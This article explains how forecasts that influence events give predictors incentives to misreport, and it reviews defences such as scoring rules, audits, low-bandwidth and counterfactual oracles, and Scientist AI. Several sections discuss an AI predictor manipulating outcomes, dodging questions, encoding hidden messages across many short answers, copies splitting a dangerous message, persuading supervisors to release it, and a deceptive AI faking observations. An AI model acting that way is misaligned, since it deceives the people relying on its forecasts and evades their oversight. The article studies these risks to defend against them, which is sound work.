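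The size of the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the predictor's influence (0.31). This fits the formula, since the Brier surface is flat where all outcomes are equally likely and gets steeper away from that point.

Oesterheld and colleagues judged misprediction with five outcomes to be "similarly problematic" to misprediction with two. They published no average for two outcomes, so the comparison is rough. But a yes-or-no question is hard to call safe in itself when it allows errors of 10 points at an influence of 0.2. It has an advantage only when the principal also replaces the Brier rule with something like the exponential rule. These are toy worlds, and nobody has measured a real forecaster's influence in a way that would show which row of the first table applies to it.

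### Honest forecasts that still favour one future

Even a rule that made every error negligible would still give the predictor an incentive to favour some outcomes over others. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the Brier rule gives a higher expected score to the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% than to the honest forecast of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that if one fixed point is a mixture of others, at least one of those others earns a higher expected score under any strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the one with the highest or lowest probability.

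The exponential rule determines which of the two it is, because its curve rises all the way from 0% to 100%. If the newspaper asks "will the bank suffer a run?" and scores the answer with K = 50, the predictor does best by reporting 92.7%, and the chance of a run is then 91.6%. If the newspaper instead asks "will the bank avoid a run?" and scores that answer by the same rule, the best report implies an 8.9% chance of a run, and the true chance is then 9.6%. Both forecasts are nearly honest, but the wording of the question determines whether the bank will probably fail or survive.

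A principal who knows which outcome it wants could use this by labelling that outcome "yes". But the predictor would then have a strong incentive to bring about whatever is labelled "yes", and the theory considers only influence through the forecast. A system that could affect the event in other ways would have the same incentive to do so. The principal would do better to remove the predictor's interest in the outcome altogether, along with any choice among fixed points.

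### Audits and repeated events

One approach is to punish false reports directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the usual score. The further a report is from the probability the event would have under an honest forecast, the more likely the predictor is to be caught and fined. In the 70% example with an influence of 0.2, suppose the chance of being caught is the square of that distance. A fine of 1, equal to the largest possible Brier penalty, reduces the predictor's best report from 76.7% to 72.5%. A fine of 10 reduces it to 70.4%.

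No fine makes honesty exactly optimal, except in special cases such as a 50% event. The expected fine for a tiny exaggeration is proportional to the square of its size, like the Brier penalty for inaccuracy, so when the exaggeration is small enough, the fine is less than the gain from influence. Chan also considers events that confident forecasts push towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The predictor then understates the probability of likely events instead of exaggerating it. Of three common rules, the logarithmic one performs worst in this case, but none is consistently best when an event's probability moves towards the forecast. A principal who does not know how people will react therefore cannot tell which rule to choose.

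Chan proposes paying the predictor a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy, and auditing its reports. The report then affects only the expected fine, which is lowest when the report is honest. This might work for a bank's analysts, whose documents a court can demand, but it is less clear how anyone would fine an algorithm. The auditor must also know the true probability, or at least be more likely to object the further a report is from it. This may be difficult because a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. A fixed salary also gives the predictor little reason to research the question.

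If the same forecast applies to several similar events, the principal doesn't need an auditor. The expected Brier penalty is the sum of uncertainty and squared error, and only the uncertainty term rewards the predictor for making the world predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes estimating the squared error alone and using it as the penalty. For two events, the formula amounts to multiplying the forecast's errors on the two events together.

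Suppose a lender predicts that two similar borrowers each have a 70% chance of repaying. If both repay, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If neither does, it is 0.49, and if only one does, it is 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. When the true chance is 70% and the two outcomes are independent, the average penalty is zero. More generally, when the true chance is q and the report is p, the average penalty is (p − q)². An accurate report therefore averages zero whatever q is, so the predictor gains nothing by making repayment more predictable. In the bank-run example, all three fixed points would score the same.

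The method works with two or more repetitions, and Boeken and colleagues show that even a noisy estimate gives the right incentive if it is correct on average. The method suits loans and routine medical forecasts better than one-off events such as the failure of a particular bank. If the outcomes move together, as they might for two borrowers with the same employer, the simple formula no longer isolates the error. Honest reporting still requires a fixed point. The intensive-care example has none, and the 70% forecast that leaves the patients without extra care still gives the smallest error.

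### Training that gives no credit for influence

Developers can also change how a predictor learns, and Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, however many outcomes the question has. The contrast between two outcomes and three therefore applies only to predictors that learn to raise their scores by influencing the outcome.

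The simplest such method is repeated retraining. In the first example, suppose a model starts by announcing 100%. The chance of a run is then 76%, so the developer retrains the model to say 76%. This lowers the chance to 71.2%, and the next forecast lowers it to 70.2%. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 70%. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives this simplicity as one reason to prefer stability to the best possible score. Another is that stability is easier to verify.

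Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the forecast in smaller steps, but it also treats the outcome as fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the gradient leaves out the report's effect on the outcome. At the honest report of 70%, the average adjustment is zero.

Small differences in the training method can undo this. Policy-gradient methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning, make a model more likely to repeat reports that scored well. If reports of 76.7% score better because they changed the event, the model learns to give them. Choosing among training set-ups by their total score can have the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues add that training may never converge, and that a model with the right incentives in training may pursue a different goal afterwards.

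A related method scores a predictor by its regret, which is how much better an ideal rival would have done. If the principal scores the rival on the outcomes that the predictor's forecasts produced, average regret falls to zero exactly when average error does. If the principal instead scores the rival on the outcomes that the rival's own forecasts would have caused, the predictor again has an incentive to steer events.

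Splitting the influence among many forecasters also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose public forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital. Each trader's error is at most its share of the capital times the usual limit. Under the Brier rule with an influence of 0.2, a trader with 1% of the capital would misreport by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The market's forecast is close to a fixed point if every trader is small, but when a few are large, the small traders' reports can be more accurate than the market's forecast.

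*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that most proofs that retraining settles on a stable forecast assume that small changes in a forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. If that assumption fails, a stable forecast may not exist. In the intensive-care example, retraining would alternate forever between forecasts of 90% and 20%. Another 2026 review, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, warns that retraining can settle on a stable forecast with a very poor score, or even the worst possible one.

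A stable forecast can still be bad for the people affected. If the newspaper's bank-run model first forecasts 55%, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 10%, and the bank will probably survive. If the first forecast is 65%, retraining moves it to 90%. The training rewards neither result over the other, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the first forecast.

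## Limiting the answer, and splitting one question into many

A principal that buys forecasts from a supplier may have no say in how the predictor learns, but it can still restrict the predictor's answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, a predictor that can only choose from a fixed list of answers judged harmless. They assume, with deliberate pessimism, that the predictor is far more intelligent than its users, that it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping their control, and that at least one message it could send would eventually lead them to release it.

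If the predictor can write freely, it may find that message. The evidence that such messages exist is slight. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing a confined AI often persuaded the person playing its supervisor to let it out. But the design works however persuasive the message is, because the predictor can only send answers that are on the list.

In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The principal can build a longer list by vetting each answer, or by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter answers. Nobody knows that length, so a cautious principal would keep answers very short.

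The principal also has to make sure that the predictor optimizes only for the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, the predictor could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together.

### What a short list does not prevent

Even answers that look harmless can change events when people act on them. In the bank-run example, the predictor does best by falsely telling the newspaper that a run is certain. If the newspaper accepts only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, the predictor can no longer claim certainty, and its best answers, 10% and 90%, are both honest. But if the newspaper accepts only 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, the predictor will still say 100%.

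The newspaper cannot know which list is better unless it knows how depositors react. Even with the better list, the predictor can choose between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail.

A longer list of allowed answers gives the predictor more chances to find one with an unusual effect. A profit forecast rounded to the nearest billion dollars leaves little room for a hidden message. A forecast to the nearest cent may have twelve digits, enough to spell a six-letter word if each pair of digits stands for a letter.

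### When naming an answer makes it true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer. Failing that, the question should be "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is also the best one for it to give.

For example, a principal might ask which of three companies' shares will rise most next week, and pay $1 for a correct answer. Without a prediction, a bank has a 50% chance of rising most, an insurer 30% and a small mining company 20%. Investors buy shares in whichever company the predictor names, so naming the bank raises its chance to 55%, and naming the insurer raises its chance to 38%. If naming the mining company raises its chance to 40%, the bank is still the best answer, so the question meets the condition.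 But few people trade the mining company's shares, so a little extra demand might raise its chance to 60% instead. The predictor would then have the best chance of earning the $1 by naming the mining company, which was the least likely to rise most without a prediction.

The condition allows an answer to influence the outcome, as long as this does not change which answer is best. For example, if naming any company raised that company's chance by the same amount, the bank would remain the best answer.

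Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the predictor can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. "Which bank will fail first?" could be such a question even if the predictor must choose from only three banks, because a short list limits the possible answers but not how strongly people react to them.

A similar problem arises when the principal acts on the answer. If it asks which research project is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project, and rewarding the predictor for how much better its choice does than the random one. Both projects receive funding, so the predictor earns nothing extra just because its choice was funded. The principal can even judge success subjectively, but it has to pay for a second project.

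### How short answers add up

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, because it distinguishes two possibilities. Two such answers have four possible combinations and carry at most two bits, and k answers have 2^k combinations and carry at most k bits. More generally, a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits.

| What the predictor may report | Possible messages | Bits |
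|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or a blank | 3 | 1.6 |
| One choice from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 |
| One probability in whole percentages | 101 | 6.7 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten probabilities in whole percentages | about 10^20 | 67 |

Five bits are enough to specify a letter of the alphabet, so a thousand yes-or-no answers could spell out a message of 200 letters. Google's product page *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) already advertises a service that evaluates 1,000 questions in one pass. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a similar service from OpenAI that accepts yes-or-no questions, choices and requests for a score.

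Such a service can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, which can carry more than one bit. When Willison asked OpenAI's model whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. A thousand such answers, given in whole percentages, could encode more than 1,300 letters of text.

These figures are upper limits, and an honest predictor would not use its answers to spell out a message. But vetting each answer separately doesn't limit what a predictor could convey with all of them together.

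Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a question with 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. The principal is confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, so it asks one predictor for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each predictor chooses from 32 harmless options, but the two choices together can form any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. If the principal can't check either half until it has both, the predictors can each send half of a dangerous message and both gain when it works.

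The principal can prevent this if it can check each half separately. Suppose a water company is looking for a leak in one of 1,024 sections of pipe, spread evenly over 32 districts. It asks one predictor which district has the leak, tests that district, rewards the predictor and shuts it down. It then asks another predictor which section within the district has the leak, and follows the same steps. The first predictor has nothing to gain from the second one's answer, because its own reward is already settled.

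The company should also reward the second predictor and shut it down before anyone acts on the two answers together. Otherwise, if the first answer happened to begin a dangerous message, the second predictor could complete it.

### Why splitting alone does not change the incentives

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A principal might hope to avoid this problem by asking only yes-or-no questions. Suppose a predictor believes that a bank has a 50% chance of merging, a 30% chance of closing and a 20% chance of passing to the state. The principal can ask for all three probabilities, or it can ask how likely the bank is to merge and how likely it is to close if it does not merge. The honest answers to the second approach are 50% and 60%, since closure accounts for 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points.

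The logarithmic rule gives the same total score either way.

| What happens | Score on the single question | Sum of scores on the split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Closure | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.5 + ln 0.6 = −1.20 |
| State takeover | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 = −1.61 |

This works because the probability of closure is the probability of no merger times the probability of closure given no merger, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same holds for any number of questions, as long as each is conditional on the earlier outcomes. A predictor that maximizes its total score therefore has the same incentives as before. If it could gain by misreporting the chance of closure on the single question, it can gain just as much by misreporting on the split ones.

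The two totals differ under the Brier rule. But the sum of proper scores along the chain is a proper score for the full list of outcomes, so the impossibility result for three outcomes still applies. It applies even if the principal scores each yes-or-no question with the exponential rule, which can make the error on a single question as small as the principal likes.

Splitting a question can also leave a predictor with a strong incentive to be dishonest about an event it cannot influence. Suppose a court will soon rule on a case against a large bank, and the bank has a 50% chance of losing regardless of the forecast. Depositors at two smaller banks read the forecast, and each of these banks then suffers a run with a probability equal to the reported chance that the large bank loses.

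If the principal asks one predictor about all three events and adds up the Brier penalties, the predictor expects the results below. In every row, it correctly reports the chance of each run.

| Reported chance that the bank loses | Penalty for the ruling | Penalty for the two runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

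The honest report has the highest total penalty. If the predictor says the large bank is certain to lose, its expected penalty for the ruling rises by 0.25, but both runs become certain, so it can predict them perfectly. A report of 0% would score equally well and prevent both runs, but the score gives the predictor no reason to choose it over the report that causes them.

If the report is r and there are m later events, the expected total penalty is 0.5 + (m − 1) × r(1 − r). With one later event, every report has the same expected penalty. With ten, the honest report of 50% has an expected penalty of 2.75, while a claim of certainty still has one of 0.5. The logarithmic rule penalizes a false claim of certainty too heavily for it to be worthwhile, but the honest report is still not the best one. With two later events, the predictor does best by reporting about 90% or 10%.

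If the principal scores the predictor only on the ruling, the honest report of 50% has the lowest expected penalty. A different predictor can forecast the runs without influencing them, because the depositors react only to the forecast about the ruling. Splitting the questions therefore removes the incentive to misreport in this example, but only because the principal also splits the rewards.

### When splitting helps

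For splitting to work, the principal must score each answer separately, and the predictor must not care about later questions. Each question should also resolve before the principal asks the next one, and the predictor should have no influence over which questions come next.

Separate scoring must also apply when developers train and choose models. Suppose a developer compares two models by their total penalty on the court case and the two runs. The model that falsely claimed certainty will have the lower total, so the developer will keep it, even if each answer had its own score. This could easily happen, because total or average accuracy is a natural way to compare forecasting systems.

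Copies of one model raise the same problem. Suppose three copies each answer one of the questions. If the developer trains the model on each answer's own score, the copy that forecasts the ruling learns to report 50%. If the developer instead rewards each answer by the average score of all three, the model learns to claim certainty, because this reduces the average penalty from 0.25 to 0.17. This happens even though each copy sees only one question, because the copies share the same parameters.

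Copies could also divide a dangerous message between them without communicating. If each copy can work out which message would succeed and can tell which half to supply, it can predict that the other will reach the same conclusion. Using models from different developers might make this harder, although models trained on similar data may still reason alike.

It is harder to ensure that a predictor gives no weight to later questions, because this depends on what it has learned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers once people use it. Under this proposal, developers may not choose between versions of the model based on how accurate their forecasts were after release, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries.

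Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor is unlikely to cause harm that requires many coordinated errors. To help a dangerous plan succeed, it would have to underestimate the danger consistently over many queries, and few of the predictors that training could produce would do this by accident. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

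These two numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how small the real ones are. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but they do not measure them in a working system. Their guarantee also covers only a single predictor, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work. The guarantee does not cover harms that a single modest error could cause, as one false forecast might in the court example.

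A model with no memory of earlier questions can still think about later ones. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading experiment in which language models bet against each other over several rounds. The researchers called a new instance of the model each round and gave it the background information again. One trader still reasoned that "my information advantage should persist through the remaining rounds". This reasoning is sensible for a trader and not a sign of dishonesty, but it shows that a model can plan for future rounds when its instructions imply that there will be some.

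Such planning matters when one forecast affects the next. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyses a series of yes-or-no predictions that shift later data. It finds that a method that accounts for its own influence when minimising loss can have larger side effects than one that ignores that influence.

Waiting for each question to resolve before asking the next is practical for a leaking pipe, but not for most forecasts that principals care about. If ten questions each take a year to resolve, asking them all takes a decade. This delay would remove much of the benefit of AI forecasters, which can answer many questions cheaply at once. Alexander notes that nobody would ask a human to forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, but an AI could do it for a little more money.

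Waiting also doesn't help if the predictor cares about its future scores. In the court example, the ruling could come before either run, and the principal could score the forecast of the ruling immediately. A predictor that expected to be asked about the runs later would still gain by misreporting its forecast of the ruling. A principal that can't wait could limit each set of simultaneous questions to events that are unlikely to affect each other, such as a bank run in one country and a harvest in another. This would keep the answer to one question from making another easier to predict, but the answers together could still convey a message.

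Finally, a predictor can gain by avoiding difficult questions. Suppose a principal asks for the chance of a bank run and plans to ask a follow-up question only if the answer is above 20%. The true chance is 25%, and the follow-up is about an event with even odds. If the predictor honestly reports 25%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.19 for the first question and 0.25 for the follow-up. If it reports 20%, its expected penalty on the first question rises by only 0.0025, and it avoids the follow-up and its penalty. The principal then underestimates the risk and doesn't look into it further.

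The principal can prevent this by choosing all its questions in advance. It can also let events determine the next question, as in the chain where it asks about closure only if the bank does not merge. The predictor then can't avoid a question by changing its report, unless the report also changes what happens to the bank.

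## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Even when a principal restricts a predictor to a short list of answers, people react to the one it gives. The principal can instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and reward the predictor only when nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of predictor a counterfactual oracle.

### How hidden answers remove the incentive

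After the predictor has answered, a random draw determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually, the principal gives the predictor a reward of zero, shuts it down and only then reads the answer. In a small share of cases, say one in a hundred, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the outcome and S is the score. I equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. If the answer stays hidden with probability ε, the expected reward is

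ε × (the expected score of o when nobody reads it).

A hidden answer cannot affect depositors or voters, so F does not depend on o in the cases that earn a reward. The predictor therefore does best by reporting its true belief about what happens when the answer stays hidden. The factor ε shrinks every expected reward by the same proportion, so the best answer stays the same.

In the newspaper's bank-run example, the predictor gained by announcing that a run was certain. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% when no forecast appears, and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If the forecast stays hidden, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79 on average and a claim of certainty scores 0.30. A printed claim of certainty would still cause a panic, but the panic would not raise the predictor's score.

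*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. A predictor has a reason to influence the world only if arrows lead from its answer, through the world, to its reward. In "read mode", the answer affects the world but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode", the reward depends on the world, which the answer does not affect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two modes in one diagram with two copies of the world, a real one that the answer can influence and a hypothetical one that determines the reward.

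The predictor cannot raise its score by influencing people, so the principal does not have to keep the answers short and can ask many questions at once, adding up the scores. In the court example, misreporting the ruling no longer helps the predictor if depositors never see the scored answers.

The design requires that the predictor cannot control or foresee the draw. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would earn zero and it would have no reason to be honest. It must also be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring. The system must also be able to measure the outcome in the hidden cases. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody can see the forecast.

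Learning is also slow, because the predictor gets feedback only on hidden answers. If the principal hides one answer in a hundred, it has to ask roughly 50,000 questions to get 500 scores.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the forecasts, the profits range from 0 to 25. When people read a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise earn 6, announcing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

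The network learned only from cases where its forecast was hidden. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. Under the formula, a company's actual profit ends up 30% above a published forecast of what it would earn if nobody read the forecast. The average squared error of the published forecasts across the 26 companies is therefore about 19.

A self-consistent forecast x for the same company must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. If the predictor announces a profit of 10.5, the company makes 10.5. The network does not learn to give this answer, because its training never depends on how readers react.

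The experiment shows how far a forecast that assumes no readers can be from what happens once people read it. It does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because profits in this world contain no randomness and each company has only one self-consistent forecast. A predictor scored on its published answers would also do best by being honest, since announcing 10.5 would give it a perfect score.

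### When another predictor fills the gap

If the principal responds to a hidden answer by asking a second predictor the same question, people will read and react to the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first predictor may anticipate this. Its forecast would then describe a world influenced by the second predictor, when the principal wanted to know about a world influenced by neither.

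This can happen without any such plan. Suppose two newspapers use copies of the company predictor, and each hides one forecast in a hundred by its own random draw. When one newspaper hides a forecast, the other has almost always published one. If a single published forecast has the full effect on profits, each copy learns from profits that the other's forecast has raised. For the company with an unread profit of 6, both copies settle on a forecast of about 10.4, close to the self-consistent 10.5. The newspapers could prevent this by sharing one draw and hiding their forecasts at the same time, but every other influential forecaster would have to join them.

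*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers the same problem for large language models. It treats such a model as predicting what would probably come next, given observations the user describes. The user could describe a world in which nobody reads the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, for example that a deceptive AI had taken control. If people commit in advance to ignoring the output in randomly chosen cases, an ignored output is weaker evidence of something strange. However, other AI systems might still predict what the output would have been, and people might act on those predictions.

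According to the paper, asking about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems is therefore more promising. For instance, the user could supply news reports of a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the user can specify only observations, which a deceptive AI could fake. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that such an AI already exists and would fake the reports. If the reported disaster had a 20% chance of happening, the model should put the chance of fakery at about 5%. If the disaster had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of fakery rises to about 91%, and the model may then predict what the deceptive AI would write.

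Even if the condition works, the forecast describes a world without AI forecasters, but real traders already use them. The paper also suggests asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. This is little help to a principal who wants to know about next year.

### When the unread answer is the one to ask for

A principal that wants a warning needs to know what will happen if nobody acts. In the intensive-care example, the most accurate public forecast, a 70% chance of death, left patients without extra care. If nobody read the forecast, the chance of death would be 90%. When doctors read a forecast of 90%, they give the extra care and the risk falls to 20%, so the forecast turns out wrong because they acted on it. Holtman (2021) makes the general point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that predictions of future risks should be self-negating.

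Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The authorities impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing reliably prevents them. No public forecast can be correct. If the authorities would do nothing without a forecast, the unread forecast is that many infections are certain, and this leads them to act. (A separate forecast for each possible decision would also work here.)

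Hiding real warnings can do harm. If a hospital hid 1% of its forecasts for 10,000 of the intensive-care patients, 100 of them would miss the extra care, and about 70 of those would die who would otherwise have lived. Doctors could use their own judgement in those cases, but the predictor would then learn to forecast what happens when they do.

Holtman avoids this drawback by hiding the answer only in the predictor's model of the world. In that model, people see a blank screen, and the predictor chooses the answer that would best predict what happens next. In reality, people see every answer, so the training record contains no blank screens and the predictor has to infer their effect from other evidence. Holtman suggests using past occasions on which people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers were as uninformative about the current question as a blank screen. The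 people in the model might also consult a second oracle, which would again break the condition that nobody reads an answer.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is less useful in an election or a financial market. A trader wants to know what a share will cost after other traders have seen the forecast too. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false. If people's beliefs affect the outcome, the forecast describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

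The resulting error can be larger than the one a dishonest predictor would introduce. In the earlier example with an influence of 0.2 and a fixed point of 70%, a predictor that exploited its influence under the Brier rule was wrong by 5.3 percentage points. Suppose the chance would be 60% if nobody read the forecast. If the newspaper prints this figure, the chance becomes 68%, so the forecast is wrong by 8 points. The predictor has no reason to mislead anyone, but depositors who believe its forecast are further from the truth than they would be with the dishonest predictor. The error disappears if the forecast's only reader cannot affect the outcome.

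### A range that leaves the predictor no choice

Heitzig does not try to remove the influence of forecasts, because people consult a predictor so that they can act on its forecasts. The concern is that several different forecasts may each come true if announced, so a predictor that picks one of them is choosing what happens.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, which affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would each prove accurate once people had read it. The 80% forecast is unstable, because repeated forecasts fall to 10% if they start slightly below 80% and rise to 90% if they start slightly above it. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that the principal fixes in advance.

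A simple rule would ask for the smallest set that contains the probability of success once people have read it. But 10% alone passes this test, and so does 90% alone, so the predictor would still have a choice. Heitzig uses a stricter test, which takes into account that readers may narrow the set down. Someone who reads "10% to 40%" might act as if the answer were 10%, or 20% to 30%. The set must contain the probability that results from every such reading, and no others. In symbols,

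C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C is the reported set and f(C′) is the probability of success if people act on the part C′. One of these parts is the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. Every set that passes the test therefore includes the no-information baseline, the probability of success when the predictor gives no answer.

Because a larger set allows more readings, a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest set that passes the test, and the predictor has to report it. A computer can build this set by starting with the baseline, adding the probability that would result from announcing it, then adding the probabilities that would result from announcing the enlarged set, and so on. The founder's baseline is 40%. Announcing 40% would lower her chance of success to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and further steps approach 10%. If the report must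 be an interval, it runs from 10% to 40%.

More generally, Heitzig proves that the interval runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that repeated announcements starting at that baseline would reach. The proof assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that this chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes. It also assumes that announcing a range never produces a chance outside those that announcing the single numbers in it would produce. Under these assumptions, the founder would receive the following answers from different baselines.

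| Chance of success with no answer | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% to 20% |
| 40% | 10% to 40% |
| 79% | 10% to 79% |
| 81% | 81% to 90% |
| 95% | 90% to 95% |

The third and fourth rows show how much the answer depends on the baseline. A difference of two percentage points determines whether the report includes a 90% chance of failure. The baseline may also be hard to define once people expect an answer, because withholding it might alarm investors.

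The intervals can also be too wide to be useful. A founder who would give up if her chance were below 30% learns little from "10% to 40%". Heitzig considers another version that includes every self-consistent forecast, which would give her "10% to 90%". If the report doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest set in Heitzig's calculation covers 10% to 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

Removing the predictor's choice can still leave its answer harmful. In that calculation, wide ranges unsettle the founder and move her chance of success towards 40%, but a report of 10% to 40% still leaves her with a chance of about 22%. Without any answer, her chance would have been 40%.

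The method can give an answer even when no single forecast is correct. In the intensive-care example, a forecast of 20% makes the true chance 90%, and vice versa. The smallest set then contains only these two numbers, provided that doctors who see both give either the usual extra care or none.

The hardest requirement is that the predictor must estimate how people would react to reports they never see. Each question produces only one published report and one outcome. Heitzig would score a model on its prediction for the published report and let a separate search procedure find the set. This avoids having to score ranges directly, but no outcome corrects the model's errors about unpublished reports. If the model wrongly estimated that a 40% forecast would encourage the founder's investors, the interval would run upwards from 40% instead of downwards. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions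 as an open problem.

### Separating the forecast from its release

Bengio and colleagues also accept that forecasts influence events. Their proposal, Scientist AI, separates the predictor from a deployment layer, a program that decides which answers people see.

The predictor gives probabilities for statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Its training data separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write without imitating their goals or deceptions. Training pushes its answers towards the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and the recorded data.

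The predictor treats the release of a forecast as an action with consequences. It can estimate the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints a forecast of 60%, and the chance if the newspaper prints nothing. The developers never use these consequences as a reward in training, although they may add later events to the data for a new model.

The deployment layer searches for a forecast that, according to the predictor, would still be correct after its release. If there are several, it must choose by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, it would release 10% if its designers counted a run as harm. The preference for a safe bank would then be a choice that people made openly. Heitzig offers the smallest self-consistent set as a neutral criterion for this step, but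 the layer releases a single answer, so it would still need a way to reduce the set to one number.

A guardrail can withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, if releasing a forecast would raise the predicted chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

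These safeguards can still fail in the intensive-care example, where no forecast remains correct after its release. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the layer to choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which is again 70% and leaves patients without extra care. The guardrail would not block this forecast, because patients would also go without extra care if it were withheld. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that other cases need separate analysis. The predictor could supply a more useful figure, the 90% risk if no forecast is released, but only if someone asked for it.

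The argument that the predictor will be accurate depends on large amounts of data and computing power, and on causal laws that stay the same over time. It also assumes that the predictor can learn what factual statements mean in fields where most of its data are claims. Safety requires that nobody chose the data or the initial assumptions to steer events. It also requires that forecasts passing through the guardrail one at a time, even perfectly honest ones, do not add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm for it. They suggest teaching the predictor how forecasts affect events by creating toy situations in which this happens and adding the results to the data. It is uncertain how well such lessons would carry over to real depositors.

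Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the whole system would be safe. Their guarantee does not cover misuse, malicious queries or autonomous agents built around the predictor. Nor does it cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as underestimating how strongly depositors would react.

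## Asking what would happen under each possible decision

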